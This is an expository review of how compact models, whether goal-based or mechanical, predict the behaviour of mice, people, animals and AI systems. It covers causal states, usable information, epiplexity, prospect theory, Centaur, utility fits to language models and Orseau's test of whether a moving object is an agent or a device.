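The mouse that never pauses twice has two causal states, one for pasts that end in a pause and one for pasts that end in a move. Sometimes the best prediction depends on moves much further back. Another mouse turns left only in runs of even length, and after an even number of lefts it is equally likely to turn either way. No rule that looks back a fixed number of turns always predicts this mouse as well as possible, because a run of lefts could be longer than that. Two causal states are still enough,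 one for an even number of lefts in the current run and one for an odd number.

Causal states predict the future as well as the whole past does. Among all groupings of pasts that do this, they have the smallest entropy, so recording the current state takes the fewest bits on average. Because a grouping loses predictive information if it puts pasts with different futures together, every other grouping that predicts this well must split the causal states into smaller groups, and splitting a group can't lower the entropy. The causal states are unique, apart from differences that have probability zero.

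The causal states are the smallest maximally predictive model, but only among models whose current state the observer can work out from the past. Generating behavior can require less memory than predicting it. Barnett and Crutchfield give an example that two hidden states can reproduce with one bit of memory. An observer can't always tell which hidden state the system is in, so the causal states track what the observer does know. There are infinitely many of them, and they take about 2.71 bits of memory.

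### Causal states of an agent

An agent's behavior depends on its inputs, and the process that supplies those inputs may have a complicated structure of its own. Barnett and Crutchfield separate the two by comparing pasts under the same future inputs. Two histories of inputs and outputs belong to the same causal state if

P(future outputs | future inputs, history) = P(future outputs | future inputs, history′)

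They call the resulting model an ε-transducer, and prove that it has the same properties of maximal prediction, minimality and uniqueness.

Suppose that cheese appears on the left or right at each step. A mouse that goes to the side where the cheese is now has one causal state, because its past makes no difference. A mouse that goes to the side where the cheese was one step earlier has two. Recording the second mouse's state takes one bit if the cheese appears on each side equally often, and no bits if it always appears on the left. Barnett and Crutchfield take the highest value over all possible input processes to get a single number for the agent itself.

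This number measures the agent's memory, not how complicated its policy is. A mouse that responds only to its present situation has one causal state and needs zero bits of memory, whether its policy is "go to the cheese" or a table with a million arbitrary rows. A two-part code would give these two policies very different lengths.

The definitions also assume that the probabilities don't change over time, which isn't true for a mouse that is still learning the maze. In a finite record, the moves that follow two different pasts will rarely have exactly the same frequencies, even if their true probabilities are equal. We therefore still need a statistical test or one of the penalties for complexity to decide which pasts to group together.

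### Observers with limited computation

Mutual information does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted note that gives the location of the cheese has the same mutual information with that location as the decrypted note, even though it is useless in practice without the key.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the observer to a set V of prediction models. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average log loss that any model in the set achieves:

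H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log f[x](y)], over all f in V

The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible model, this is Shannon's mutual information, and processing a message can never increase the information it carries about something else. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, because decrypting the note makes its contents available to models that could not have decrypted it themselves.

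Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error of an estimate from N observations is at most

4R + 2B √(2 log(1/δ) / N)

R measures how well the models in V can fit random noise, and B limits how large the log loss on one observation can be. A more flexible V therefore makes overfitting more likely. But a model's length adds no further penalty, so a huge table and a short planner get the same penalty if both are in V.

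Finzi and colleagues object that limiting the time a model takes to make a prediction doesn't limit the time it takes to find the model. They return to the two-part code and search only among programs P that run within a time limit T:

P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

The epiplexity of the data X is the length of the best program, and is meant to capture the structure that an observer can learn. The time-bounded entropy is the expected length of the data given that program, and is meant to capture what remains unpredictable to that observer. For the output of a secure pseudorandom number generator, the time-bounded entropy is provably nearly as high as possible, while the epiplexity is close to constant. The output's Kolmogorov complexity would be low, because the generator and its starting number are a short description of it.

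Searching through all programs is impractical, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method closely resembles the one Yang and colleagues used to measure a network's complexity. A more rigorous method uses a second network that learns from the first. The two methods generally rank datasets similarly, but the simpler one typically gives estimates several times larger, so the absolute numbers warrant some caution.

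In one experiment, networks predicted a row of binary cells after 48 updates by a fixed rule. A rule that produced a repeating pattern had little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy. Another rule had high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the networks couldn't learn to predict its results. A third rule produced moving patterns that the networks could partly learn, and it had high epiplexity.

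More computation can also make the best description shorter. In a related experiment, networks with limited computation seemed to learn a growing collection of rules about how patterns move and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, a network that worked through intermediate steps gave a shorter total code, and epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think this network had probably learned the simple underlying rule.

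The same could happen with agents. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned to play chess from the rules by playing against itself. An observer with unlimited computation could describe its play compactly by giving the rules and the training procedure, then predict its moves by repeating the training. Ordinary observers can't do this, so they need a longer description that runs faster. Similarly, someone who doesn't have time to run the mouse's planner may do better with a table.

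Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity for choosing training data rather than models, and they warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular new task. Its definition includes a time-limited two-part code, which is the part that is useful for choosing between models of an agent.

None of these criteria refers to goals. Under them, a program that plans a route to the cheese and one that looks up each move can differ only in length and running time. Causal states depend only on the agent's policy. McGregor and colleagues also start from the policy, but they ask which combinations of goals and beliefs would make it optimal. There are generally many, and they all share the same causal states because they describe the same policy. A goal enters the comparison only if an observer includes a goal-based model among the candidates.

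## Which compact models predict people, animals and AI systems best?

Researchers have tested compact models most thoroughly on how people value gambles. In one well-studied experiment, a four-parameter theory captures almost everything anyone could predict from the gamble alone. The evidence on games, animals and AI systems is more mixed, and the best models there don't always contain a goal.

Raw accuracy is hard to interpret because people respond differently to the same situation. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, gives an example from an experiment in Zurich, in which 179 students stated the certain sum they would accept in place of various gambles. For a gamble that paid 20 Swiss francs with probability 0.95 and nothing otherwise, their answers ranged from 1 to 20 francs, with a mean of 15.16 and a standard deviation of 4.26. A model that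 makes the same prediction for every student has an average squared error of at least 18 on this gamble, even if it predicts the mean exactly.

### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, deal with this problem by placing a theory between a naive rule and the best possible one:

completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best)

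Each E is an expected error on new data. Completeness is 0 for a theory that predicts no better than the naive rule and 1 for a theory that captures all the predictable variation.

To estimate E_best, they use a lookup table that stores the average answer to each gamble. Like the table of the mouse's moves, this is a mechanical model with one row per situation. It comes close to the best possible rule only if each row has many answers. The Zurich data contain 8,906 answers to 50 gambles, or about 178 per row.

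The naive rule prices each gamble at its expected value, as a rational agent would if it only wanted as much money as possible on average. Expected utility theory adds a parameter α, so that a prize of z francs is worth z^α. If α is below 1, each additional franc is worth less than the one before. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, also distorts the probabilities. In the version that Fudenberg and colleagues tested, the price of a gamble that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise is

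w(p) z₁^α + (1 − w(p)) z₂^α, where w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

A fourth parameter takes the place of α for losses. They fitted each model to nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, ten times over:

| Model | Fitted numbers | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0 | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 1 | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 4 | 67.38 | 95% |
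| Lookup table | 50 | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory is a goal-based model. Its utility function gives the value of money, and its planner has a bias that distorts probabilities. With the fitted parameters (δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525), the planner weights a 95% chance as about 70% and a 5% chance as about 10%. For the 20-franc gamble, the formula gives a price of 15.1 francs, very close to the students' mean, whereas the expected value is 19. The fitted exponents are 1.024 for gains and 0.975 for losses, so the utility function is almost the same as in the naive rule, and nearly all the improvement over that rule comes from the planner.

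The lookup table predicts slightly better than prospect theory but needs 46 more numbers. As a rough estimate, if errors are independent and follow a bell curve with the same spread for every gamble, the table's lower error saves about 0.02 bits per answer on new data, or 174 bits for all 8,906 answers. On the data used for fitting, the saving would be closer to 240 bits. BIC's penalty for 46 more parameters is about 300 bits, so prospect theory gives the shorter total description. With 50% more answers, the table would probably overtake prospect theory, as the mouse's table did, but it still couldn't predict answers to a 51st gamble.

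### Restrictiveness

A theory could also reach 95% because it is flexible enough to fit anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, test this by inventing data. They draw random sets of prices f for the gambles and find how closely the theory can match each set. The discrepancy for one set is

D_f = d(theory, f) / d(naive, f)

Here d is the mean squared difference between two sets of prices, computed with the theory's best-fitting parameters. Restrictiveness is the average of D_f over the random sets. It is close to 0 for a theory that can fit almost anything and close to 1 for a theory that fits invented data hardly better than the naive rule.

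The random prices weren't completely arbitrary. Each had to lie between the gamble's two prizes, and a gamble that was better in every respect could not have a lower price. For the 25 gambles that involved only gains, the results were:

| Free parameters | What they change | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, γ, δ | Utility and planner | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| α, γ | Utility and planner | 0.84 | 0.43 |
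| γ, δ | Planner only | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| α | Utility only | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The full theory closes 95% of the gap between the naive rule and perfect fit on real data, but this is less impressive because it also closes 71% on invented data. The version that changes only the planner closes 91% on real data and 51% on invented data, so its fit is more specific to people. The version that changes only the utility function for money closes 18% on real data and 19% on invented data, so it fits real students no better than it fits random numbers.

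These figures depend on how the researchers generate the data. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly changed the distribution of random prices, the full theory's restrictiveness varied between 0.17 and 0.41. For gambles with three possible prizes, it was 0.50. They later redefined restrictiveness. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) presents the new measure as the theory's average d divided by the naive rule's average d. This gives less weight to random sets that happen to resemble the naive rule.

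### Fixing the parameters in advance

Fitting somewhat improves even a restrictive theory's predictions. Einsiedler measures how well earlier research on gambles predicts the Zurich answers without fitting to any of them. She turns published estimates into a probability distribution over each theory's parameters, draws 1,000 sets of parameters from it, and averages their errors on the 25 gain gambles. Her baseline is the midpoint between the two prizes, which assumes nothing about behavior.

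Prospect theory keeps 66% of the completeness it has when fitted, and expected utility keeps 85% of its smaller total. Disappointment aversion, which adds to expected utility one parameter for how much people underweight the better prize, keeps only 3%. Its fitted version describes the average student moderately well, but that success on these data came almost entirely from fitting.

Averaging the errors of separate draws is a hard test, because a theory scores worse whenever earlier studies disagree about its parameters, even if their average is about right. Prospect theory still scored well ahead on completeness and was about as restrictive as disappointment aversion. The published parameters were less accurate for losses than for gains.

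### One model for each person

The models in all these comparisons predict an average student, but individual students may follow different rules. Cueva chose a model separately for each of the 179 students using refined MDL, the criterion that measures a model's flexibility by how well it could have fitted every possible record.

His simulations show why he didn't just count parameters. He compared two models with two parameters each: a version of expected utility and a version of dual theory, a rival in which money has its ordinary value and people distort only the probabilities. Both expected utility parameters control how quickly the value of money levels off, so they largely duplicate each other, while the dual theory parameters control different features of the distortion. The penalty for flexibility was 2.7 bits for expected utility and 7.4 bits for dual theory.

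When expected utility had generated the data, AIC and BIC picked it only 48% of the time. They give both models the same penalty, and the more flexible model could often fit the noise better. Cross-validation, which tests each model on data held back from fitting, picked expected utility 68% of the time, and refined MDL picked it 99% of the time. A model's flexibility also depends on the experiment. If all the prizes are similar, changing the curve that relates money to its value hardly changes any prediction, so a model that can adjust only that curve becomes less flexible.

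For the real students, the criteria disagreed about how much detail to include:

| Criterion | One planner parameter | Two planner parameters | Full prospect theory | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined MDL | 86 | 56 | 15 | 22 |
| BIC | 49 | 70 | 44 | 16 |
| AIC | 29 | 53 | 76 | 21 |
| Cross-validation | 26 | 43 | 78 | 32 |

Of the 22 other students under refined MDL, nine matched the expected-value rule. So for 151 of the 179 students, the shortest description uses the plain value of money as the utility function and puts any individual differences in the planner.

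Cross-validation estimates how well each model will predict more answers from the same student, and the full theory scored best most often. But the table doesn't establish which model is correct for each student, because each student priced only 50 gambles, and in the simulations a flexible model often scored better than the simpler one that had produced the data.

### Games and social dilemmas

Compact theories also do well in some games. Fudenberg and colleagues analyzed the first moves of people playing unfamiliar two-player games with three actions each. Cognitive hierarchy theory supposes that some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and others reply to a mixture of these less sophisticated players. In every game in the data, the theory predicted the action with the highest average payoff, which is also what a goal-based model predicts if the player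 crudely assumes that the opponent chooses at random.

In 359 games where no action was worse than another whatever the opponent did, this prediction was wrong 49% of the time. A lookup table of the most common action in each game was wrong 41% of the time, so the theory's completeness was 68%. In games where one action was much better than the others against a random opponent, the prediction was wrong 28% of the time and the table 27%, so completeness rose to 97%. The theory is also very restrictive, according to Fudenberg and colleagues. A simpler version, in which everyone aims for the best reply to random play but sometimes errs, is even more restrictive and fits the real data better.

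Goals were less useful in an experiment on cooperation that Cueva reanalyzed. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, one player moved first and the other responded. Each of 96 participants wrote down whether they would cooperate as first mover and how they would respond to each possible first move. There are eight possible plans, so reporting one without a model takes 3 bits.

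He tested five utility functions, each combined with a planner that makes random errors. Pure self-interest took 3.16 bits per participant, more than guessing, and altruism took 3.73. The best model, *Homo moralis*, took 2.68 bits. It assumes that people weigh their own payoff against the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do.

A mechanical model that lists how often each plan occurs can do slightly better. Of the 96 participants, 65 chose one of two plans, so this model needs only about 2.5 bits per participant, including the bits for the list itself. The comparison slightly favors the list, because Cueva's code includes a penalty for flexibility with every participant, whereas the list is sent only once. The list would also be useless if the payoffs changed, but the utility functions might adapt.

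Some regularities still have no good compact model. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to invent random sequences of eight coin flips and tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. The theories they tested assume that people switch between heads and tails too often. The best one had a completeness of 24%, measured against a table with one row for each of the 128 possible sequences of seven flips.

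### More data and larger models

The Zurich experiment used only 50 gambles, which limits how much a flexible model can learn. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a study with about 13,000 choice problems. They trained neural networks under different constraints, some of which forced a network to take the form of an existing theory. With this much data, less constrained networks predicted better than the classic theories. A more compact model predicted almost as well as the best network. It combined two utility functions and two ways of distorting probabilities, in proportions that depended on the problem.

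When there is less data, a good theory can make machine learning more accurate. Ido Erev and colleagues developed a model of choice called *Best Estimate and Sampling Tools*, or BEAST. It starts from the difference in expected value between two options, then adds the difference between a few imagined outcomes of each. Some are imagined with a bias, for example as if all prizes were equally likely or as if the worst would happen. Like prospect theory, BEAST is a goal-based model in which people want money and plan imperfectly.

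*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) uses BEAST's predictions as an input to a machine-learning system. The comparison with prospect theory and other rivals used 182 problems for training and 48 for testing. With BEAST as the only behavioral input, the system had an equivalent number of observations of 16.75, meaning it predicted how often people would choose an option about as accurately as the average of 17 people's choices would. The paper recommends starting from a good descriptive theory when data are limited. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) applies the idea to language models, which can train on 20,000 artificial problems labeled by BEAST before they train on human choices.

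Centaur is the least compact of these models. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The resulting model predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did, and it also predicted choices in some modified and new tasks.

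Centaur is not a short description of those choices. If each choice had only two options, we could record all 10 million in 10 million bits without any model. Even at one bit per parameter, the language model would take 7,000 times as many bits. Centaur can shorten the description only if the sender and receiver already have the language model, so that only the changes from further training count toward the length.

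Critics mostly accept Centaur's predictions but dispute what follows from them. Binz and colleagues present the model as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls its performance remarkable, but questions whether reproducing behavior shows that a model resembles the mechanisms of human thought. In *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. This is also a failure of prediction, and it shows that a model can match behavior across many experiments and still be badly wrong about a new one.

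### Small networks and short programs for animals

Most comparisons on animals use learning tasks. A rat, for example, chooses repeatedly between two levers that give water with different and changing probabilities. The usual compact model keeps a value Q for each lever and updates it after each reward r:

Q ← Q + a(r − Q)

The number *a* sets how fast the rat learns, and a second number sets how strongly it favors the lever with the higher value. This is a simple goal-based model because the modeled rat acts to get rewards.

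Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar modeled choices with tiny recurrent neural networks, which carry a few numbers from one choice to the next. In *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), they report that networks with one to four units often predicted individual animals and humans better than classic models did. In these tasks, the tiny networks were also about as accurate as larger ones.

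These networks are mechanical models. They take reward as an input, but nothing in their design requires them to favor actions that bring more of it. They can learn habits that the standard model leaves out, such as repeating the last choice whether or not it was rewarded. A network with two units has a tiny memory, but its full description is longer than that of a classic learning model because it has dozens of adjustable weights rather than a handful of parameters.

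In their 2025 paper *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues searched for short programs that predict behavior. A language model writes candidate programs, and an evolutionary search keeps and modifies those that predict best. Using data from humans, rats and fruit flies on a reward-learning task, the search found programs that predicted each species' behavior better than the best hand-designed models. People can read these programs and look for quantities that act like values or goals, which is much harder to do with a neural network's weights.

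### Utility functions for language models

Researchers have fitted goal-based models to AI systems too. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes experiments that ask language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then test whether one utility function can account for the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a spread σ_x, and the probability that the language model prefers x to y is

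P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If x has an average utility one unit higher than y and both spreads are 1, the probability is 0.76.

A utility function that fit a set of preferences well would compress them a lot. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 outcomes, so listing an arbitrary preference for each pair takes 4,950 bits, whereas ranking the outcomes takes about 525. Arbitrary preferences usually don't fit any ranking. If the preference in each pair is chosen at random, on average a quarter of all triples form a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. The paper reports that the preferences of more capable language models fit a utility function more closely.

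The fit covers only the models' stated preferences, and a mechanical rule may explain some of them. For example, a language model might always pick the first option. If researchers show each pair in both orders and combine the answers, the model will seem indifferent between all outcomes, although that simple rule predicts every answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that language models' stated preferences on cultural questions were very unstable across presentation formats. A utility function fitted to answers in one format may therefore predict poorly in another.

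### Systematic and inconsistent errors

A language model's mistakes can also show how well a single goal describes it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's errors into bias² and variance, and calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". Here, variance measures how much one model's answers differ between repeated attempts at the same task, not between samples of data. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias, as we would expect if it were consistently pursuing the wrong objective.

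In the study, the AI systems' errors became more incoherent the longer the systems spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. These results are compatible with *Utility Engineering*, because a system can state consistent preferences between outcomes and still fail inconsistently at long tasks.

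A goal can also predict a system well when the system's incoherence is high, because incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, however small the total error is. Suppose an AI answers a question with four options many times. It is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other three options. With squared error, bias² is 0.013 and variance is 0.187, so incoherence is 93%. For an AI that guesses at random, both are 0.75, so incoherence is 50%. The goal of answering correctly predicts the first AI well but doesn't help predict the second, even though the first has higher incoherence.

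Bias is also only weak evidence of a wrong goal. An AI that has learned a false fact will give the same wrong answer every time, even though it is trying to answer correctly. A goal-based model should represent that error as a false belief.

### Do the winning models contain goals?

The best compact models of risky choice contain a goal, but so do nearly all of their rivals. Expected value, expected utility, prospect theory and BEAST all assume that people want money. Comparing these models can show which planner predicts best, but not that a model needs a goal.

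The 20-franc gamble gives a rough idea of how much the goal contributes to prediction. The midpoint of the prizes, 10 francs, is 5.16 below the students' mean. A rational agent that wants money would pay 19, which is 3.84 above it. Measured by squared error, assuming this goal removes about 45% of the midpoint's avoidable error on this gamble, and prospect theory's biased planner removes almost all the rest. Other gambles would give different shares.

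Goal-based models had mixed results in the cases where they were compared with mechanical models. Prospect theory gave a shorter total description than the lookup table in the rough calculation above, although the table predicted slightly better. In the prisoner's dilemma, a list of frequencies was shorter than any of the utility functions. For reward learning in animals and people, tiny networks with no built-in goal often predicted best. In all three cases the mechanical model had data from the same task it was predicting, and assuming a goal helps least when such data is available.

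## When does a goal predict a system better than a mechanical rule does?

A goal predicts a system better than a mechanical rule does when the system takes different routes in different circumstances but keeps heading for the same result. One goal then covers many moves that a mechanical rule would have to cover one at a time. Orseau and colleagues used this comparison to calculate the probability that a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons is an agent rather than a device.

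### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

An observer doesn't know in advance which mechanical rule or which goal might fit the triangle. The calculation therefore averages over all the candidates of each kind:

M_d(y|x) = Σ w_d d(y|x)

M_g(y|x) = Σ w_u π_u(y|x)

As before, x stands for the situations and y for the moves. A device d gives the moves probability d(y|x), and an agent with utility function u gives them probability π_u(y|x). The weights w add up to 1 within each mixture. If an agent and a device are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

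P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y|x) / (M_d(y|x) + M_g(y|x))

In each of a device's 24 contexts (its last move and the cell ahead), the four moves have unknown probabilities. Averaging over all possible values of these probabilities gives

M_d(y|x) = Π 3! × T_c1! T_c2! T_c3! T_c4! / (T_c + 3)!

The product runs over the contexts c. T_c is the number of visits to context c, and T_c1 to T_c4 count how often the triangle made each move there. Under this formula, if the triangle has made a move k times in n visits to a context, the mixture predicts that move on the next visit with probability (k + 1)/(n + 4). If the triangle always turns right in some context, the predicted probabilities of "right" are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on.

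For the agents, Orseau and colleagues first work out the best moves from every cell to each balloon. Averaging over the planner's error rate, with a uniform prior, then gives

π_u(y|x) = 1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)) × Π 1/b_t × Π 1/(4 − b_t)

T is the number of moves, k is how many of them were best moves, and b_t is the number of equally good moves at step t. The first product covers the steps on which the triangle made a best move, and the second covers the rest. Each balloon has a weight of 1/4.

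Suppose the triangle walks 20 steps to a balloon without a mistake, and only one move is best at each step. The planner gives this walk a probability of 1/21, and multiplying by the balloon's weight of 1/4 reduces it to 1/84. Uniform guessing gives the same walk a probability of about one in a trillion.

### Six walks on a grid

Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of each probability in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A smaller number means a better prediction, and a difference of n nats corresponds to odds of eⁿ to one in favor of the better predictor.

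| Walk | Mechanical rules | Goals | Odds implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| 66-step route where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Changing goals midway | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
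| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for a device |

(For wall-following, Orseau and colleagues print a posterior that implies a lead of 17.2 nats, while their likelihoods give 25.5. The triangle comes out as a device either way.)

A mechanical rule predicts circling easily. A tight loop uses four contexts about six times each, with the same turn every time, and predicting six such visits to one context takes 4.4 nats. The balloons don't help predict the loop, and the goal-based mixture does worse than guessing, which would take 34.7 nats.

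The 66-step route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct walk, even though at least 15 of its steps must have been mistakes. (A step away from the balloon lengthens the route by two, and bumping into a wall lengthens it by one.) The route is long and the balloon is hard to reach, so the route includes many correct moves that a local rule would not have predicted, and these outweigh the errors.

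The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts the wall-following triangle's walk well without a goal of avoiding walls. Someone watching might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that isn't one of the four goals.

In the fifth walk, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one, which no single goal explains. With one fixed goal, the goal-based mixture needs 92.1 nats for this walk, and the odds are a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. Orseau and colleagues then let the goal change after step t with probability 1/(t + 1). If the goal never changes, this option adds at most ln(t + 1) nats, or 4.6 nats after 100 steps. A change at step 20 takes about 4.4 nats. Here the option saves almost 62 nats and reverses the result, though the devices had no similar option to change their rules midway.

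### What the odds depend on

Uniform guessing takes 138.6 nats for 100 moves, so both mixtures predict the random walk worse than guessing does. The probability that the triangle is a device is still 0.92, because Bayes' rule is comparing only the two mixtures. If uniform guessing were a third candidate with the same prior weight, it would get about 95% of the probability and the device mixture less than 5%.

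Guessing is a mechanical rule, so "device" is an acceptable label for this triangle. But the device mixture predicts it badly because it must estimate separate probabilities for each context, and some contexts came up only a few times. In one of them, the triangle happened to turn right on all four visits. The 0.92 means only that the goal-based mixture did slightly worse.

The odds also depend on the list of goals. If every cell of a 100-cell grid were a possible goal, each would have a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/4. This could add as much as 3.2 nats to the direct walk and reduce the odds for an agent from 940 to as little as 38 to one. The odds also assume an equal prior. An observer who thought that only one moving triangle in a thousand was an agent would find the two possibilities almost equally likely after the direct walk.

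A more serious problem is that the two mixtures use different information. The planner has a map and the triangle's location, whereas a device uses only its last move and the cell ahead. So the goal-based mixture may do better on some walks because of the map. One mechanical rule missing from the comparison is "move in the direction of the magenta balloon". It would make the same predictions as the goal unless a wall blocked the way. An agent would then go around the wall, while a device with this rule would keep bumping into it.

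### How large can a goal's advantage be?

As long as the triangle keeps walking efficiently to balloons, the goal-based mixture's lead can grow without limit, because none of the 24-context devices can plan a route. A richer set of devices would cap the lead.

Suppose that the devices include every computer program, weighted by length as in Solomonoff's mixture. An interpreter for agents, c bits long, can then turn any agent into a device that makes the same predictions. With the same kind of weights for utility functions,

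M_d(y|x) ≥ 2^(−c) M_g(y|x)

The odds in favor of an agent can therefore never exceed 2^c to one, however long we watch. A 20-bit interpreter would limit the odds to about a million to one, while an interpreter of several thousand bits would allow far higher odds. But after enough efficient walking, most of the weight in the device mixture would belong to programs that contain a planner, so the "device" model would itself be goal-based.

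Orseau and colleagues suggest using the speed prior for devices, which greatly weakens this limit. Under that prior, translating an agent into a device adds c + log₂ t bits to the penalty, where t is the running time, so a billion steps of planning add about 30 bits beyond the constant c.

Orseau and colleagues correct for the agents' unpenalized planning by counting the length of a utility function twice. An agent whose utility function takes ℓ bits then has a penalty of 2ℓ, while its translation into a device has a penalty of c + ℓ + log₂ t. If ℓ is larger than c + log₂ t, the translation has the smaller penalty whatever the system does. With an interpreter of 2,000 bits (c) and a billion steps of planning (t), this is true of any utility function longer than 2,030 bits, or about 250 characters of ordinary text. A program whose goal is to win at Go could still count as an agent, but a person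 whose goals take a page to write down would tend to count as a device. Orseau and colleagues offer the doubling only as an example, and they used neither prior in the grid experiments.

### Do people infer goals this way?

Orseau and colleagues designed their calculation for an artificial observer and didn't compare it with human judgments. But people do seem to choose between possible goals in a similar way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested a model that runs a planner in reverse. For each possible goal, the model calculates how probable the observed actions would be if the planner were pursuing it. Bayes' rule then gives

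P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a 17-by-9 grid with a wall and three goals marked A, B and C. The experimenters told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

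The most informative animations had a gap in the wall. The shortest path to goal B went through the gap, while the shortest path to goal A went around the wall. After going around the wall, the dot moved for a while in a direction that suited both goals equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a dot that wanted to reach B would have used the gap.

In a second experiment, 16 people saw a whole path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw one to four complete paths and predicted the route from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with four models. Three of them invert a planner, and the fourth assumes that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved toward. The correlations were:

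| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The experiment on new routes tested whether people avoid overfitting when they attribute goals. With enough subgoals, any path can be fit perfectly, because the alien could have wanted to visit every square it crossed. People inferred a subgoal when the alien made a detour that no obstacle explained, but not when it was only going around a wall. They became more confident when the alien passed through the same square from several starting points. The subgoal model matches these judgments because it gives complex goals a lower prior probability, so an added subgoal has to explain enough of the path to outweigh the lower prior. A two-part code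 trades off simplicity and fit in the same way.

The first experiment supports inverse planning less strongly than the correlation of 0.97 suggests. A model that looked only at the latest move reached 0.96, because all the models make similar predictions on most paths. The difference came mainly from animations like the one with the gap. No single model did best in all three experiments, so Baker and colleagues still had to explain how people know which kind of goal to consider.

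The participants also knew from the start that they were watching an agent, so the experiments show how people choose between goals, but not how they decide whether something has a goal. To model that decision, Baker and colleagues propose adding a higher level that would compare intentional, animate and inanimate explanations of the same motion. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices has much the same structure.

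### Goals in the eyes of infants

Experimenters can't give an infant a cover story, so experiments with infants come closer to testing whether an observer will attribute a goal without being told to. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reported the first of a series of such experiments. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes the method. Infants watch an animation in which a ball repeatedly jumps over an obstacle and comes to rest beside another ball. When they have lost interest, the experimenters remove the obstacle and show two new events. In one, the ball makes the same jump as before, and in the other, it goes straight to the second ball.

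A rule that repeats the old motion predicts the jump, whereas the goal of reaching the other ball predicts the straight path. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. Other infants, who had first watched the ball jump while the obstacle stood behind it, out of the way, did not show this difference, presumably because the jump had never been an efficient way to get anywhere.

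Twelve-month-olds also seem to infer goals they never see achieved. In another animation that Csibra describes, a large ball chased a small one. The small ball slipped through a gap too narrow for the large one, which went around. The experimenters then widened the gap. Infants looked longer when the large ball still took the detour than when it followed the small ball through.

Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, say that infants apply a principle of rational action, under which a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach the goal, given the physical obstacles. They suggest that infants can do this without attributing beliefs or desires to the ball. An infant needs only to see the obstacle and the end state and to expect an efficient path between them. This amounts to modeling the ball with a utility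 function and a planner but no separate set of beliefs, as Baker and colleagues modeled the aliens. Such a model fails when an agent acts on a false belief.

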